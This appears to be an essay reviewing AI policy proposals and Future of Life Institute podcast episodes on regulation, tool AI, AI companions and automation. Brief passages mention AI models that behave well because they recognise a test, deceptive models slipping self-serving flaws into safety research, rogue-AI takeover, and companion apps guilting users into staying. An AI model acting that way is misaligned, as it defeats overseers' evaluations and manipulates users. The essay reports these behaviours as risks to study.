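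Radical optionality means avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up the government's ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock assume that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what such AI would be like, that its military uses would make some regulation unavoidable, and that governments need years to build the necessary expertise.

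Winter and Bullock take a radical position on spending. They want governments to devote almost unlimited money and effort to preparation, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to gather evidence and become more resilient, but someone who expects AI's effects to take decades has much less reason to spend almost without limit.

Winter and Bullock would start with rules that gather information. Transparency rules make companies publish it, while reporting rules make them send more sensitive material to a government office. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mostly transparency laws. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked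 Biden's executive order on AI. Once such rules exist, Winter and Bullock would add independent audits to check that companies follow their own safety plans.

Winter and Bullock also want protection for employees who warn the government about a danger even when nobody has broken the law. For example, an early version of Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical, yet they think a company could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and stayed within the law. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage those risks.

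Information is of little use without people who understand it. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the US gives its counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Winter and Bullock propose writing the American centre into law, expanding its testing and creating a reserve of private experts for emergencies. In the *Lawfare* interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) also discussed the risk that Europe's precautionary approach will produce rules its regulators lack the expertise to enforce.

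Cybersecurity belongs on the list because a government cannot delay or restrict a model that a foreign spy has already copied. Winter and Bullock want detailed voluntary standards for AI companies, which the government could later require of federal contractors. The Pentagon already does this with its suppliers.

They also want laws that regulators can update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That sum leaves out earlier experiments and other costs, so comparing it with the bill's threshold exaggerates the problem, but legislators would still have needed a new bill to change the $100 million figure.

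The plan depends heavily on the tests that Prunkl and Manheim criticise. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, even an honest company will send the regulator a reassuring report that is wrong. Winter and Bullock are enthusiastic about evaluations, but they would be more persuasive if they spent longer on this problem.

Winter and Bullock answer fears of government abuse more carefully. They left wider emergency powers out of the plan, and they use the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to illustrate the danger. In their view, the government appears to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company for legal positions it took in a contract negotiation. Yet they accept that people might want the government to have the same powers in a real emergency.

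Political control could also make it harder to recruit experts, because few scientists will leave a well-paid job for an agency that might change direction after every election. Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in July, and one reader responded that a recent Supreme Court ruling had ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission by letting the president dismiss its members at will. The ruling matters less for the American testing centre, which was never independent.

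### Waiting or banning

Winter and Bullock reject the kind of ban Miotti wants. They argue that AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries, and that slowing AI down has its own dangers because AI could prevent catastrophes such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also think a treaty against developing the most advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future. They ask people who disagree to support their measures anyway while campaigning for more.

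Nate Soares argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025) that people get no second try with superintelligence, which is the main reason for not waiting. An option is worth keeping only while someone can still use it, and Soares thinks the chance to ban superintelligence disappears once a company builds it. Winter and Bullock reason similarly when they warn that a government that waits for unmistakable evidence before preparing will probably be too late.

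They could reply that a prepared government would need less time to act. They also favour "if-then" rules, which take effect when a particular event occurs and would combine the two positions well. But they do not specify which event should trigger strict limits. Another of Bullock's readers called timing the harder problem. Without an agreed trigger, officials would have to decide during a crisis, under pressure from companies with a lot to lose.

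The choice therefore depends largely on how much warning there will be. With several years' notice, radical optionality looks better because it avoids a ban that may prove unnecessary. It could fail if the only warning is a few months' notice from inside one company. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging because a company must understand warning signs before it can report them, and OpenAI took weeks to understand signs that some of its own staff had seen.

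Supporters of a ban would still need most of what Bullock wants, because inspectors could not enforce a treaty without technical staff, company reports and whistleblower protections. The two camps could work together for some time before they had to settle their disagreement. Bullock concedes that people who are confident in the benefits of strict rules can reasonably want them now.

### Preparing for several futures

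Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI risks, discussed "defence in depth" on 2 April. This means using several safeguards, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Against an engineered pandemic, these might include chatbots that refuse to help, companies that screen DNA orders, and early detection of outbreaks. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the safeguards share a weakness, more attacks get through. In the Hugging Face incident, two of OpenAI's safeguards were missing at once. The Future of Life Institute lists cyber-attacks, job loss and concentrated power among the other dangers that Ang and Docker covered.

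In theGPT podcast's first episode of 2026, released on 7 January, Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), discussed two opposite dangers, domination and chaos. Strict central control might stop a rogue AI but give too much power to whoever is in control, while spreading powerful AI widely could set off runaway competition. The Future of Life Institute says the episode also covers secure code, formal guarantees and bargaining with AI's help. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that software meets a specification, which helps only if the specification includes everything that matters. David Dalrymple, who had led ARIA's work in this area, explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) why he had changed direction. He still considers verified software essential but no longer thinks global coordination on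 safe AI is plausible, which is a problem for the cooperative future Ammann hopes for.

Oly Sourbut's 20 January episode was about using AI to improve human judgement through collective fact-checking, scenario planning and standards for honest AI reasoning. X's Community Notes, an example of collective fact-checking, shows a correction publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. AI could draft such corrections much faster, but people who rely on it may get worse at checking claims themselves. Sourbut and Docker spent thirteen minutes on human use of AI and the atrophy of skills, and the Polish colonoscopy results suggest that the worry is reasonable.

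Ryan Kidd and Nathan Labenz discussed using AI for safety research in *Can AI Do Our Alignment Homework?*, which FLI released on 6 February. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. AI could speed up this research, but a deceptive model might produce plausible work with a flaw that suits its own aims, so people or trusted systems need to be able to check the results. Kidd and Labenz also asked whether safety research can avoid making AI more capable, since it has often failed to do so. For example, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models safer, and it helped turn them into the chatbots that started the commercial race.

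## AI companions, work and the argument for tools that do not replace people

In his May interview, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Anthony Aguirre linked superintelligence to two more familiar worries, chatbots that people treat as friends and software that takes their jobs. He was discussing "A Better Path for AI", the essay series FLI launched that week. According to the show notes, he described races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, and argued for tools under human control instead.

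### The four races

Social media companies competed in a race for attention. They earn more from advertising when people stay longer, so they trained their recommendation systems to keep people scrolling. In the race for attachment, each company wants its chatbot to be the one a person confides in. Most people can easily stop using a dull app, but it is harder to leave something that feels like a friend.

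In the race for automation, companies compete to sell employers a replacement for their staff. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre writes that the big companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people, because it could largely or entirely replace workers. The last race is for superintelligence, which its builders expect to bring enormous economic and military power.

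All four can concentrate power. A company that chooses what a billion people read can influence what they buy and how they vote. A company that people confide in also knows what each of them fears. Automation moves income from workers to the owners of AI, and workers who are no longer needed can't bargain by threatening to strike.

Aguirre expects the winner of the fourth race to lose control of what it wins, and he makes the same argument about rival countries. In a talk summarised in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, he also rejected the hope that many AGIs would keep each other in check, because weak ones could quickly make themselves stronger.

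Governments can tax, sue or break up a company that wins any of the first three races, but if Aguirre is right, nobody could do this to a superintelligence. The races are linked mainly by money, since sales of chatbots and office automation help pay for the data centres that train the next model.

### Tool AI

Tool AI is AI built for a particular purpose and kept under meaningful human control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these is easier to control. AlphaFold, for example, only predicts protein shapes and takes no actions of its own.

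"A Better Path for AI" is about how to make companies choose such designs. Donline (2026), a blog whose author signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, posted what appears to be FLI's launch message. Its main proposal is an "autonomy-responsibility framework", in which the law would make controllable tools a better business than autonomous agents. Aguirre's earlier essay describes one way to do this. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. Developers who could show that their system was narrow, weak or passive would be exempt.

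The other proposals are oversight that gets stricter as capability and risk increase, and limits on computing power meant to block superintelligence. Aguirre also discussed access limits and external guardrails with Docker. A guardrail outside the model can work even when training has failed to make the model behave well, but the Hugging Face incident showed that it is not guaranteed to.

Aguirre's plan also needs international cooperation, which progressed a little in the week of his episode. On 14 May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced in Beijing that America and China would begin talks on AI safeguards. *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, a monthly newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, lists autonomous weapons and unexpected model behaviour among the topics for the talks, but not a limit on superintelligence.

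The biggest problem for tool AI is competition from agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that waits for a person to approve each step will lose to one that does not. The popularity of coding agents supports this. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre replies that tool AI would still be an enormous industry, because companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised. That shows tools could be profitable, but not that they could outcompete agents.

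Liability would narrow the gap for ordinary accidents, because a company that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes will charge more for it. Liability works less well for catastrophes, which could cost more than any company owns, so the limits on computing power would have to be the main safeguard against them.

Tool AI would not end the race for attachment either. A user may still become dependent on a companion app that has one purpose, only talks and does whatever the user asks.

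### The attachment argument

Zak Stein, who researches child development and education, explained the psychology of AI companions on 5 March. The clearest account of his argument is the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, a summary of an interview he gave to another podcast. Attachment is the system that bonds infants to their caregivers, and those early bonds become the pattern for later relationships. Stein thinks AI companions exploit this system without giving users a person to bond with.

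The press has focused on "AI psychosis", in which people lose touch with reality after long conversations with a chatbot. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called the concern a "moral panic". Stein thinks the extreme cases draw attention away from a much more common problem, which he calls subclinical attachment disorder. People with this problem come to prefer intimacy with machines to intimacy with friends, partners or parents, but aren't ill enough for a diagnosis.

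Stein disputes the common comparison between AI companions and the teddy bears children have always loved. Stein says a bear never tries to convince a child that it is real, and that it helps the child learn to cope while a parent is away. A healthy child still prefers the parent. Stein fears that AI companions give adults back a comfort object they had outgrown, and that these adults stop calming themselves.

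Stein's explanation of psychosis is more speculative. He suggests that people exercise their "mirror neurons" for hours on a chatbot with no inner life, and that this damages their ability to test reality. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal do the same. Scientists still dispute what they contribute to human empathy, and any link to psychosis is even less established. Stein's wider argument does not depend on them.

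He would keep AI tools narrow and deliberately boring. An AI maths tutor would teach maths and tell the teacher when a pupil was doing well, so that the praise came from a person. A therapist commenting on the Center for Humane Technology's article found these principles reasonable but insufficient, because people had lost their communities long before AI companions arrived. If the therapist is right, better-designed chatbots would leave many users as lonely as before.

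Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies turned this into a political argument on 26 May. According to the Future of Life Institute's notes, he said that a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm children's growth. Children learn from having a brother or sister who gets bored, wants a turn and needs an apology. Toscano also discussed why society as a whole may need to govern the technology. One family can ban a phone or an app, but if every classmate has it, the child is left out.

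The episode came out a day after *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which is about AI. One chapter of the episode covers the Catholic response. The principle of subsidiarity in Catholic social teaching holds that larger institutions should support families and other small communities without taking over their work. This gives Toscano a reason to object to a company that takes over part of a parent's role, but it would also make him wary of a government that did the same.

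Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, raised the same concern about schools in *How AI Is Replacing Children's Ability to Think*, an undated episode probably from the summer. She supported limits on screens for young children and on social chatbots for pupils under 16, but also wanted teachers to be able to use AI.

A trial in Turkey suggests she is right to separate the two. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice and published the results in 2025. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later unaided exam. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

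Claire Boine, a law professor at the European University Institute, discussed companies' incentives on 12 June. The Future of Life Institute's notes list design choices and free-to-start business models as causes of dependency. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, let people chat for free and charged them for a romantic relationship. This model gives a company a strong incentive to get users attached before asking them for money.

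In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard studied one such design choice by examining 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In 37% of the goodbyes, the app tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. People mostly stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

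European law would not cover most of this. The AI Act bans manipulative AI only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and otherwise mainly requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, let people claim for psychological damage only if it is medically recognised, which by definition excludes Stein's subclinical disorders.

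In the United States, legal protection for users of AI companions depends heavily on which state they live in. Since January 2026, California has required companion apps to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children every three hours that the chatbot is not human, but a company can meet both requirements and still profit from users' dependence on its app.

Sherry Turkle, who has spent decades at MIT studying people's relationships with computers, appeared on 22 October, soon after the book *Artificial Intimacy* came out. Turkle's objection is more about what friendship is than about harm. In an earlier lecture with the same title, Turkle (2023) calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy", because they have never lived a human life and feel nothing about the losses people describe to them.

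An interview on Sherry Turkle's website describes a man in a stable marriage whose wife is busy with work and children. He goes to a chatbot for sexual interest and, above all, to be told that he is right and a great guy. He might well score better on a loneliness questionnaire afterwards. Turkle could still object that he has replaced his wife's attention, which is scarce and sometimes critical, with effortless praise, and no trial can settle whether that is a bad exchange.

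Meia Chita-Tegmark's episode of 27 October went beyond companions to AI's wider effects on human psychology, including disengagement and manipulation. Chatbots can manipulate people without acting as their friends. In a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive about politics. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

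### What studies of companion use have found

The best evidence for companions comes from De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). Talking to a companion for 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. People who used a companion daily for a week also felt less lonely after their conversations. This is good evidence of short-term relief, but Stein worries about the effects over years.

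In a longer trial in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or by voice, for personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have used it more. Being assigned personal conversations rather than open-ended ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence, which is evidence against the idea that intimate topics make people dependent.

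Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the MIT researchers on this subject, appeared on the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast in August and argued that developers should judge AI by how much it improves people's lives rather than by short-term engagement. The largest trial, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025), suggests that engagement does not always improve people's lives. They varied how strongly models sought a relationship with users and tested them in trials with 3,532 people. Over a month, people enjoyed relationship-seeking models less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and more desire for future AI companionship. Extensive use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

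This evidence supports a weaker form of Stein's argument fairly well. People do get attached to AI companions, and they can stay attached after the pleasure fades. The trials have not shown that ordinary use damages people's ability to form relationships, but they lasted a month at most. They also studied adults, so his claims about childhood are largely untested. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% had tried a companion, but 80% of those users still spent more time with real friends than with companions.

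### Work after automation

Deric Cheng of the Windfall Trust discussed work in the 27 January episode, *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI*. In a modern economy most adults get their income from a job, and governments pay for much of the welfare state by taxing wages. In the US, payroll taxes alone raise about a third of federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and governments would lose tax revenue just as more people needed help.

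Cheng's episode covers new tax and welfare systems. One idea in this field is the windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020. Under it, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became a substantial share of the world economy. Such a promise is easier to get before anyone knows which company will earn that much. Governments could also tax profits or computing power, or give every citizen shares in AI companies.

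All of these are harder to do across borders. If an American AI system replaces call-centre workers in Manila, most of the profits will go to America, where the Philippine government cannot easily tax them. Cheques would not replace workers' bargaining power either. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has to keep them reasonably content, but people who live on government payments have much less leverage over it.

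Li-Lian Ang's April episode includes a chapter titled "Gradual disempowerment and jobs". Gradual disempowerment is the theory that people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling, because companies and governments would stop needing them and eventually stop serving them. If the theory is right, mass automation could lead to the same loss of control as a takeover by a rogue AI, only more slowly.

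Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter *Obsolete*, discussed why companies would pursue this in *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us* on 13 October. Employers pay workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, far more than they spend on software, so investors who put hundreds of billions into data centres have a reason to want AI that competes with workers as well as other software. In a 2024 article for *The Nation*, Lovely also argued that the industry's opposition to California's bill SB 1047 undercut its earlier calls for AI rules.

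The job market does not yet look much like the world Cheng is preparing for. The title of an August 2026 paper by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen begins "No Widespread Displacement", though the paper found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A gap that size is serious for people starting a career. It fits the idea that AI does junior staff's tasks first, but it does not show whether AI will go on to replace their managers.

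### A wider coalition, or a distraction?

FLI has gained allies through these subjects. In March, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI to "shield families from AI harm", according to FLI's *Media room*. In May, FLI announced more than $1.5 million for 16 religious projects on the race to AGI. Weingarten gave FLI a link to organised labour, which seldom agrees with DeSantis.

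FLI's polling helps explain the strategy. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported that 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must stay in control of AI, and 77% that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment. These were the two most popular principles in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Both are easy to agree with, though, and neither requires people to give anything up. Asking people whether they would delay possible cures to ban superintelligence would better test support for the Statement.

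Critics such as Eryk Salvaggio usually make the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2025. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They did not test whether news about companions distracts people from the risk of extinction, but the result gives some reason to doubt that worrying more about one risk makes people worry less about another.

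The danger for FLI is greater with legislators, because their time is limited. A state could pass a strict companion law, satisfy most of the parents who had asked for it and leave the training of superintelligence unregulated. This had not happened everywhere. On 27 May the Illinois House passed SB 315, which would require large AI companies to report their models' catastrophic capabilities and undergo a yearly outside audit.

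Pope Leo's encyclical is the best example of concern for human dignity leading to concern about superintelligence. Will Jones, who runs FLI's religious outreach, called it "a direct rebuke" of the companies' plan to build superintelligence. Because it starts from dignity rather than a forecast of extinction, it can help FLI reach many people who would never read a paper about rogue agents.

But these allies may not want exactly what the Statement asks for. Its ban is conditional, and someone who opposes superintelligence because they think machines should not replace parents, friends or workers would have no reason to change their mind if the safety problem were solved.
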